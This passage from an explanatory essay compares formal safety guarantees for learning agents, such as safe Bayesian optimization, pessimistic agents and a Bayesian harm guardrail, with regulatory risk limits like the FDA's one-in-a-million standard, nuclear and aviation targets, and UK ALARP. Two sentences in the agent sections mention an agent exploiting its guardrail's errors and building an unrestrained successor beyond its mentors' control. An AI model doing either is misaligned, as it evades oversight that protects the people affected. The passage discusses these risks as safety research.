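Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses the proven band, as in the rows of the table with B = 10 and B = 20. It restores the guarantee for an engineer who knows a valid B. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but a follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), concludes that nobody can currently derive a reliable limit on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how quickly a motor responds, but she can't turn that into a value of B. She can't find B by trial and error either,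 because the trials already have to be safe.

The other repair is an algorithm called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which doesn't use the statistical model for safety. It needs only L and E, where E is the largest possible measurement error. It adds a setting to the safe set if

**measured score at a tried setting − E − L × distance ≥ threshold**

Suppose a test flight scores 5, the error is at most E = 1, and the score changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance. The true score there is at least 4, so with a threshold of 0, every setting within 2 units must be safe. This guarantee has no δ because the conclusion is certain if L and E are correct. The algorithm still uses the error band to decide which safe setting to try next, but the engineer can make the band as narrow as she likes without adding risk. This freedom is probably why LoSBO performed best in the table,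 although Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores well.

L and E at least have a clear physical meaning. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers could derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that engineers must judge case by case whether the assumptions hold. In their experiments, they calculated L from the true function, which nobody can do with a real machine, and added 10% for safety.

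The limit on noise can also be wrong. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that radar sensors, laser sensors and network delays can produce extreme errors much more often than the usual assumption allows. In other systems, the size of the error depends on the setting. Their algorithm draws many samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest ones to set the width of the band. It can handle extreme errors, but it still requires the norm, as well as a realistic model of the noise.

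### An agent that plans for the worst

SafeOpt needs someone to define an unsafe score, but nobody could write a complete list of unsafe outcomes for an agent acting in the world at large. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids catastrophes its designers never specified.

The agent considers a large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates as it observes more. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent asks a mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

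Let E be any event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E, over its whole life, is at most

**(1 − β) / (c × w)**

Here *w* is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model, and *c* is its initial probability for a hypothetical world-model divided by *w*. The hypothetical model behaves identically to the true one until E happens, then gives zero reward forever.

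Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so the twin remains *c* times as probable as the truth. Misleading observations could make the truth look improbable, but the chance that its probability ever falls to a thousandth of its starting value is at most one in a thousand. If β is close enough to 1, the twin almost certainly stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

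The designers don't need to describe E or be able to recognize it. The agent only has to consider a wide enough range of world-models to include the twin, but this requirement limits how much computation determining whether E has happened can take. The agent can also do more than imitate the mentor. In an example Cohen and Hutter give, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

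The designer can choose δ here only indirectly, by setting β. Suppose *w* is one in a million and *c* is one in a thousand. To reduce the probability of causing E to one in a million, she would have to set 1 − β to 10⁻¹⁵. In reality she would know neither *w* nor *c*, so she couldn't tell which δ she had achieved. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make *w* quite large. But it wouldn't raise *c*, because nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish the twin from the truth.

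The theorem also doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. The agent is an idealization, since its calculations are intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve similar pessimism with a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is now a large penalty that the designer picks. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. If the value it expects from the future falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the agent's confidence returns. The agent also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from them.

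The safety result applies to events that are simple to describe. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize the event E. If

**L ≥ 2^(K + C)**

where C is a fixed constant, then the agent never causes E until a mentor has caused it. There is no δ in this result. It is certain for events below some level of complexity and gives no protection against a first occurrence of more complicated ones. Unlike the bound on the pessimistic agent's risk, it doesn't depend on how much probability the agent gave to the true world at the start.

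However, each additional bit of complexity doubles the penalty the designer needs. An event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, requires an L of more than 10³⁰ even if we ignore C. A program that recognizes a fatal crash in a camera feed would surely be much longer. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit on how many times the agent is likely to hand over control because it has lost confidence, but that limit is proportional to L. When L is 10³⁰, the agent could hand over control at every decision in any realistic run without exceeding the limit.

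Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other problems. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it might never perform better than its mentors can. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop that successor.

### A harm limit for each action

A designer could also leave the agent as it is and check its actions one at a time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold C.

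They compare the estimate to the advice of a committee. Each member has a different theory about the world, and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts disaster. If the committee instead adopts its highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who thinks any given action is disastrous, so the guardrail has to exclude theories that the evidence makes implausible.

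It does this with a number α between 0 and 1. The guardrail works down the list from the most probable theory and includes each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. A smaller α includes more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is included at every step. In that case, the guardrail's estimate is always at least as high as the true probability of harm.

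The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent gradually infers the list from noisy payouts. If a payout is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

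The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates. This is a problem because the guarantee requires a tiny α. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so α must be below 0.00005 for a δ of 0.05, and below about one in a billion for a δ of one in a million.

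A loose threshold was unsafe even when the researchers gave the guardrail the true probability of harm. This guardrail almost eliminated deaths when the threshold C was small, but deaths were frequent when C was 0.1. The researchers point out that an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

The designer therefore has to choose two numbers. δ limits the chance that the guardrail underestimates the danger, and C limits the estimated probability of harm that it allows at each step. The probability of harm over a run of T actions is at most about δ + C × T. To keep this bound below 1% in a game of 25 steps, δ and 25 × C must add up to less than 0.01, so C must be less than 0.0004. Longer runs require a much smaller C, and the guardrail's estimates have to be accurate at that scale. Bengio and colleagues expect a practical guardrail to approximate the probabilities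 with a neural network, and they warn that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Limits on the average

SafeOpt requires strong assumptions because it tries to avoid every unsafe trial. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops the assumptions about the safety function and accepts some unsafe trials in return. The designer chooses the largest share of trials that may be unsafe. The algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction to adjust the error band according to how reliable its past decisions were. If the feedback about safety is exact, the share of unsafe trials stays within the limit. If the feedback is noisy, the share stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the designer knows how often large errors occur.

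The consequences of a 1% limit thus depend heavily on what it applies to. The table compares three such limits for runs of 1,000 actions, assuming the risk is as high as each limit allows.

| What the 1% limit applies to | Result over 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| The probability of any unsafe action during the run | 1 run in 100 includes an unsafe action |
| The probability of harm at each action | 99.996% of runs include harm |
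| The share of actions that are unsafe | Every run includes 10 unsafe actions |

To guard against catastrophe, the designer needs to limit the probability of failure over the whole run. A limit on each action also works if it is small enough for the number of actions. Limiting the average failure rate across actions isn't enough, because that allows unsafe actions as long as enough safe ones accompany them. Conformal prediction also corrects itself only after mistakes, which doesn't help if the first mistake destroys the robot.

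Limits on the average make sense when failures are recoverable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests many molecules on patients and wants to limit how many cause side effects. Fiedler and colleagues note that some robots can crash without damage, and that accepting a few crashes may lead to a better final design. An engineer could also apply such a limit to warning signs, such as a drone tilting too far, but she would have to show how often a warning sign leads to a crash.

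The theorems work for any δ between 0 and 1, but researchers may not have tested them at the levels a dangerous application would need. Fiedler and colleagues used a δ of 0.01 for runs of 20 trials. The drone experiment had no δ because its band was a guess. Cohen and Hutter leave δ as a symbol, and Bengio and colleagues varied α and C in their experiment without fixing a δ.

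## Where does the one-in-a-million standard come from?

Regulators have used a one-in-a-million standard for decades, and a designer choosing a failure probability may be tempted to adopt it. The figure comes from American rules about cancer-causing drugs in meat, where it meant a lifetime risk of cancer from one compound, estimated from animal experiments. Nobody derived it from a theory of how much risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation regulators started from accident and death statistics instead, but their limits also contain numbers that somebody simply chose.

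### One in 100 million

*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the one-in-a-million standard to the discovery of small amounts of a cancer-causing weedkiller in American cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959. The health secretary advised people not to buy any cranberries that year, which nearly ruined the industry. The secretary's department asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which carcinogens were safe, and at what doses.

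Two of the institute's scientists answered that experiments can never demonstrate absolute safety. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, give the example of 100 mice that receive a substance and develop no tumors. The true risk P could still be as high as the solution of

**(1 − P)^100 = 0.01**

which is 4.5%. At that risk, a group of 100 mice would stay free of tumors one time in a hundred. Mantel and Bryan warned that a regulator who insists on zero risk may end up accepting this sort of evidence, and with it a considerable hazard. They suggested naming some very small risk and calling it "virtual safety". Their example was one in 100 million, and they said that other arbitrary definitions would do as well.

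To show directly that a dose met this standard, with 99% confidence, a laboratory would need about 460 million mice without a single tumor. Mantel and Bryan therefore worked out the safe dose from a small experiment:

1. Find the highest risk consistent with the results, such as 4.5% for 100 mice without tumors.
2. Locate that risk on a bell curve. The lowest 4.5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.695 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest 100-millionth lies more than 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917.
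3. Assume that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk down the curve by one standard deviation. Most substances that scientists had tested responded more sharply than this, so the assumption should err on the side of caution.
4. Divide the tested dose by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

If no mice develop tumors, the divisor falls to about 1,000 in a test of 1,000 mice and rises to 190,000 in a test of ten. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to test more animals.

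When someone asked Mantel how he had chosen one in 100 million, he replied, according to Kelly, "We just pulled it out of a hat." That was reasonable in a paper about statistical methods, since the procedure works for any target. But some people who liked the idea of virtual safety didn't want a single number. *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs*, an article in a cosmetic chemists' journal, suggests that the level should depend on the product's purpose: perhaps 1 in 100 for a cancer drug, and less than one in 100 million for a decorative cosmetic.

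### How the limit became one in a million

A 1958 law known as the Delaney clause bars food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress later made an exception for drugs given to livestock if an approved test finds no residue in the meat. The exception mattered for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that made cattle grow faster. Whether a test finds residue depends on how sensitive it is, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how small an amount the test must be able to detect.

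In the Federal Register (1973), the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's procedure and gave their figure of one in 100 million as its example of a suitable risk. This was the risk to one consumer exposed to the compound every day for life. The FDA called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative".

The proposal kept Mantel and Bryan's number but dropped one of their safeguards. Instead of assuming a deliberately weak relationship between dose and risk, the FDA planned to estimate it from each experiment, with an allowance for statistical error. Mantel and Bryan had warned against this. A very large experiment almost eliminates statistical error, but the relationship may still be different at doses far below those tested.

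The FDA's final rule of 1977 raised the permitted risk from one in 100 million to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes, quotes the FDA's explanation from 1979. The agency had decided that the earlier level was "unduly limiting" and brought no substantial benefit to public health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer in humans, so that farmers could use the drugs. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and took the more cautious number.

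These are reasons for choosing a small number that isn't too small, but they don't single out one in a million. The FDA also compared its limit with the risk of dying in a motor accident, which it put at about 1 in 4,000 per year. However, the one-in-a-million limit was for a lifetime. Spread over 70 years, it is 1 in 70 million per year, about 17,500 times lower than the risk from motor accidents.

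A limit on risk also has no practical effect until someone converts it into a dose, and the result depends on the method. With Mantel and Bryan's bell curve, raising the permitted risk a hundredfold raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, another set of notes with quotations, describes a different method, which the FDA adopted in 1987. It draws a straight line from a cautious estimate of the risk at a dose that gives about 1% of the animals cancer down to zero risk at zero dose. Lowering the risk from 1% to one in a million means dividing the dose by 10,000 with the FDA's method, but only by about 270 with Mantel and Bryan's. Two agencies could therefore set the same one-in-a-million limit and permit doses that differ nearly fortyfold.

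eCFR's current *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) applies the one-in-a-million figure to the lifetime cancer risk of test animals. The FDA assumes that the dietary concentration that gives the animals this risk would not significantly increase the risk for people. Until 2002, the agency could treat a residue below this concentration as "no residue" even when a test detected it. The FDA dropped that definition after the Justice Department concluded that the law did not support it. The one-in-a-million figure still determines how sensitive the residue test must be, but meat now passes only if the test finds nothing.

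### Did anyone justify the number?

In 1991 Kelly telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace and many others to ask where the one-in-a-million standard came from. No official at any agency that used the figure knew. One person had assumed people liked it because it "sounded like such a nice phrase", and another told her she shouldn't be asking.

Kelly mainly objects that agencies changed the number's purpose. The FDA had used it to mark risks too small to consider, and others then treated it as the most risk anyone should have to accept. She compares this to a speed limit. If nobody could measure whether a car was completely still, a regulator might treat anything below one mile per hour as stationary, but that wouldn't mean cars on the highway should go no faster than that.

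Kelly overstates how little debate there was. She reports that the FDA received only two comments on its proposal, but the FDA wrote in 1979 that "many comments" had called one in 100 million unnecessarily strict. By 1987 the agency saw a clear consensus that a one-in-a-million risk was insignificant, but less agreement about higher levels. So the number received some scrutiny as a limit for drug residues. Her objection to using it elsewhere is stronger, because agreeing that a risk is negligible doesn't settle how much to spend on reducing risks to that level.

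The EPA has generally used a range of acceptable risks. Under its 1990 plan for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, an added lifetime cancer risk between one in a million and 1 in 10,000 is generally acceptable. The risk is an upper estimate for an individual exposed to contamination from the site. Officials start from one in a million and may choose a less strict target if site conditions justify it. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan and argued that a single strict limit would have eliminated many possible remedies before officials could compare them.

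The EPA's 1989 rule on benzene, an industrial carcinogen, uses two risk numbers for different people. The limit on cancer risk is about 1 in 10,000 for someone who lives near a plant and breathes the highest concentration for 70 years. The EPA also tries to keep the risk below one in a million for as many people as possible.

### What regulators did in practice

*Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined 132 decisions by US federal agencies to see which cancer risks led to regulation. It used each agency's own estimate of the risk before the agency acted. These estimates were upper limits. For example, the FDA estimated that the sweetener saccharin caused up to 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but said the true number could be as low as zero.

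Agencies regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed individuals a lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000. When a very large share of the country was exposed, they regulated every chemical with a risk above about 3 in 10,000. They took no action on risks below 1 in 10,000 if few people were exposed, or below one in a million if the whole population was. Between these levels, they usually acted if regulation cost less than $2 million per life saved, although Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals.

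The expected number of cancers depends on population size as well as individual risk. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk, we should expect one extra cancer. If 230 million people, the US population in the study, each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, we should expect 230. Regulators might ignore both risks, even though the individual risk is 100 times higher in the small group and the total harm is 230 times higher in the large one.

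In one case, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that process phosphorus. It admitted that the risk to the most exposed people was relatively high and might have justified regulation by itself. But the expected number of deaths was low, and the agency also considered the cost.

According to Kelly, the study shows that regulators in practice accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000. That fits the decisions about small populations, but it leaves out that regulators were stricter about risks to the whole population. This difference may also reflect the politics of the time. Most of the decisions for which Travis and colleagues could compare individual and total risk came from the Reagan administration. Before 1980, agencies had generally treated a risk of one in a million as negligible whatever the size of the population.

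### Nuclear plants: a fraction of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took ordinary life as its starting point. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks that people nearby already face. There are two separate goals:

- **Accidental death.** In the 1980s, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year. One thousandth of that is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million per year. This is the limit on an average neighbor's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident.
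- **Cancer.** About 2 Americans in 1,000 died of cancer each year. One thousandth of that is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000 per year. This is the limit on the average risk of fatal cancer from the plant among people in the surrounding area.

The accident and cancer rates come from statistics, but the 0.1% was a judgment about what counts as an insignificant addition. Oddly, under this method the permitted risk from the plant goes up if the rest of life becomes more dangerous, unless regulators keep using the old statistics, as they have in this case.

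Deaths among neighbors are hard to predict because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and how much radioactive material escapes. The NRC therefore also uses a target for core damage, which happens when the fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged. Its frequency should be below 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, per reactor per year. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, also gives a figure of one in a million per reactor per year for a large release of radioactive material. The paper describes both figures as requirements for operators, but the NRC adopted its safety goals to guide its own decisions, not as conditions that each plant must meet to get a license. France's threshold for core damage is ten times stricter.

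If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, a reactor meets the accident goal only if an average neighbor's chance of dying soon afterwards is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴, or 0.5%. The corresponding limit for cancer is 2%. Protections outside the core have to keep the risk within these limits, so a reactor that meets the core-damage target could still miss both safety goals if its containment building were weak or the evacuation failed.

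### Aircraft: a budget divided by a guess

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour began with accident records. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the reasoning in *System Design and Analysis*:

1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational causes and problems with the airplane.
2. Failures of the airplane's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours.
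3. New designs should do no worse, so the total probability of a serious accident from system failures should be at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
4. Suppose that an airplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic. If they share the total equally, each gets 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The last step lets engineers check one failure condition at a time. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a design met the target until they had analyzed every system on the airplane together. But the count of 100 is an admitted guess. If an airplane had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be one serious accident per million hours, matching the historical rate from all those causes combined.

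The historical record is also a modest standard. It reflects the safety that earlier airplanes achieved, and regulators assumed that passengers who had accepted those airplanes would accept new ones that were no worse. Since the limit is a rate per flight hour, it permits more accidents as people fly more.

### Converting the limits to a common unit

The table gives each limit as a probability per year. It assumes a 70-year lifetime, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year and would die in any serious accident, and an airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year.

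| Limit | Original form | Per year | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan | 10⁻⁸ per lifetime | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | A person gets cancer from one substance |
| FDA, drug residues | 10⁻⁶ per lifetime | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | A consumer gets cancer from one compound |
| EPA, waste sites | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per lifetime | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | A person gets cancer from one site |
| NRC, accidents | 0.1% of accident risk | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | A neighbor dies soon after a reactor accident |
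| NRC, cancer | 0.1% of cancer risk | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | A neighbor dies of cancer from the plant |
| Aviation, all system failures | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | A passenger dies |
| Aviation, all system failures | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | An airplane has a serious accident |
| Aviation, one failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | An airplane suffers that failure |
| NRC, core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | A reactor core is damaged |

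By this calculation, the aviation target gives an occasional passenger about 140 times as much risk per year as the FDA permits from one compound. Only the order of magnitude is informative, because the FDA's figure is a cautious upper limit on the risk of getting cancer, while the aviation figure is an average for fatal accidents. Dividing a lifetime risk by 70 also spreads it evenly over the years, although a cancer may appear decades after the exposure.

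The rows about people and the rows about machines measure different risks, so their numbers shouldn't be ranked against each other. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, caused no immediate deaths. To convert the core-damage target into a risk for one person, an analyst would need to know how often such damage releases radioactive material and how the release affects people nearby. The risk to one person also doesn't give the chance of many people dying at once, which some regulators limit separately.

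How strict a one-in-a-million limit is also depends on the period it covers. One in a million per year is 70 times looser than the FDA's lifetime limit, and one in a million per flight hour would be 1,000 times looser than the aviation limit for a single failure condition.

The limits also differ in how they treat risks from several sources. The aviation limit comes from dividing up a total, so the individual limits add up to that total if the guess about failure conditions is right. The FDA sets its limit for each compound separately, so someone who ate residues of 100 compounds every day, each exactly at the limit, could have a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000.

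## How does the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" decide that a risk is low enough?

Kelly objected that agencies took a number meant for negligible risks and used it as the maximum risk anyone should have to accept. British regulators use separate numbers for these two purposes. They normally forbid an activity if its risk is above the higher number, whatever its benefits, and they don't usually ask for further improvements if its risk is below the lower one. In the wide range between them, a company may impose a risk only if it has made that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

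The approach came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk workers and the public should tolerate. He thought public opinion should underlie such judgments, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators made them. HSE responded in 1988 with the first edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). In 2001 it extended the approach to every industry it regulates.

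### The boundaries

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, except in unusual circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the other two regions | The operator must reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below one in a million | Inspectors don't usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

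HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for a benefit, such as electricity or a wage, and expect someone to keep reducing it where possible.

HSE justified the boundaries by comparing them with risks that people already ran. Its 1992 list gives these approximate risks of death per year:

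- 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend
- 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in dangerous industries such as mining
- one in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home
- 1 in 10 million from lightning

The limit for workers therefore matches some of the most dangerous ordinary jobs. The limit for the public is ten times lower and close to the risk from road traffic, which killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time. For the lower boundary, HSE also notes that a person's average annual chance of dying over a lifetime is about 1 in 100. An extra risk of one in a million raises that by one part in 10,000.

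These comparisons show what risks people put up with, which may differ from what they should have to put up with. A climber chooses to climb, but someone living beside a chemical plant may have had no say in the risk. HSE acknowledges that people can reasonably view two equal risks differently, and that experts alone shouldn't decide what is tolerable.

In practice, the upper limits rarely affect whether a risk is accepted. In 1999–2000, the risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explains that the limits reflect the activities that are hardest to control. A low average can also hide higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap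 safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

For most hazards, then, the decision depends on what "reasonably practicable" means.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already interpreted these words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. Under the judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk is insignificant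 compared to the sacrifice.

An operator must therefore adopt a precaution even if the money, time and trouble it takes somewhat outweigh its benefit. The operator also carries the burden of proof, so it has to adopt the precaution if the evidence is inconclusive. For a learning agent, the time and trouble would include the hours a mentor spends answering the agent's questions.

### A worked example

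HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, but its inspectors have rules of thumb. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous sites, uses this ratio:

**disproportion factor = cost per death prevented / official value of preventing a death**

The official value of preventing a death reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people would each pay £1.65 to lower their own risk of death by one in a million, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one death on average. That was roughly the official value in 2008, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide to major accident hazards that HSE has since withdrawn.

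When the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, an operator can refuse a precaution if it costs more than about 2 times the value of its safety benefit. When the risk is close to unacceptable, the cost must be at least 10 times the benefit before the operator can refuse. Between these levels, inspectors use their judgment.

Suppose a certain kind of leak at a chemical plant would kill ten people, and engineers expect one such leak every 2,000 years. An automatic shutoff valve would prevent four in five of these leaks. It costs £750,000, including maintenance, and lasts 25 years.

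1. The valve reduces the frequency of leaks from 0.0005 to 0.0001 per year, a reduction of 0.0004.
2. Over 25 years, it prevents 0.0004 × 25 × 10 = 0.1 deaths on average.
3. The cost per death prevented is £750,000 / 0.1 = £7.5 million.
4. The disproportion factor is £7.5 million / £1.65 million, or about 4.5.

The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs £750,000 and provides £165,000 worth of safety, a ratio of about 4.5. Under ALARP, the answer depends on how large the risk is without the valve. If the most exposed neighbor has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of dying in a leak, which is half the limit for the public, inspectors would probably make the operator install the valve. If that chance were close to one in a million, a ratio of 4.5 would probably be enough to justify not installing it.

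A full analysis would also give less weight to benefits in the distant future. At HSE's recommended effective rate of 1.5% a year, this raises the factor to about 5.5. The operator would also have to subtract its own savings, such as from avoided damage to the plant, from the cost.

The frequency of leaks is a much larger source of doubt. HSE warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table shows how errors of that size change the undiscounted result.

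| Leaks without the valve | Deaths prevented over 25 years | Value of those deaths | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 200 years | 1 | £1.65 million | 0.45 |
| One in 2,000 years | 0.1 | £165,000 | 4.5 |
| One in 20,000 years | 0.01 | £16,500 | 45 |

The valve is well worth its cost in the top row but not in the bottom row. Because assumptions can change the result this much, HSE expects operators to test how much their conclusions depend on them, and doesn't let operators rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone.

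Leaving out the probability of an accident can make a decision look easier than it is. HSE says it is obviously proportionate to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. If preventing a death is valued at £1.65 million, the cost is less than 10 times the expected benefit only if the measure removes at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of the explosion.

### Good practice and new technology

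Most operators never need to do this calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) tells inspectors to start by comparing the operator's precautions with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law in that kind of case. These include official codes, technical standards and trade association guidance. HSE considers costs and risks when it recognizes a standard, so an operator that follows the standard doesn't normally have to weigh them again.

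Good practice is a minimum. An operator can use a different method if it is at least as safe, but can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Good practice also differs from best practice, so HSE doesn't automatically require every company to match the stricter precautions that a few take voluntarily.

If a new technology has no established good practice, the operator must follow whatever existing practice applies and work out the rest from first principles. HSE reduces this to asking "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer, the operator systematically lists possible precautions and adopts each one unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

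HSE tells inspectors to apply the precautionary principle when the potential harm is serious but the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a precaution with confidence. In those cases, it expects operators to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight. When an accident could have severe consequences, HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure.

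The rule is useful for a learning agent whose chance of catastrophe nobody can estimate well, because an inspector could still require a shutoff switch or a period of supervision. But even with every reasonable precaution in place, nobody would know how large the remaining risk was.

### A duty without a number

ALARP is a duty to keep reducing risk and doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Two plants can both comply even if one is much more dangerous than the other. For example, HSE accepts that bringing an old plant up to the standard of a new one may not be reasonably practicable.

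The duty's requirements can also change while the risk stays the same. If the price of the shutoff valve fell from £750,000 to £300,000, the disproportion factor would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, and an operator that had been allowed to refuse the valve would have to install it. HSE expects operators to keep reviewing their precautions as technology and knowledge change. If new evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, operators may be able to relax some precautions.

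HSE says that the operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues even after the risk falls below one in a million, although inspectors may decide that a small further reduction isn't worth their time. By contrast, under a guarantee with a chosen failure probability δ, a designer who proves that an agent's risk is at most δ has met her target, even if a cheap extra safeguard would halve the risk.

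Complying with ALARP doesn't rule out accidents either. HSE calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people", but says the only way to eliminate an activity's risk is to stop the activity.

### Criticisms

Critics of ALARP in the nuclear industry say that people treat the boundaries as targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the government commissioned, gives radiation limits as an example. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from a risk of one in a million per year and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about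 0.08.

The Taskforce also describes how safety standards tighten as the industry's performance improves. In 2006 ONR's predecessor, then a division of HSE, lowered the dose benchmarks because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had barely changed. In one reactor design, engineers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

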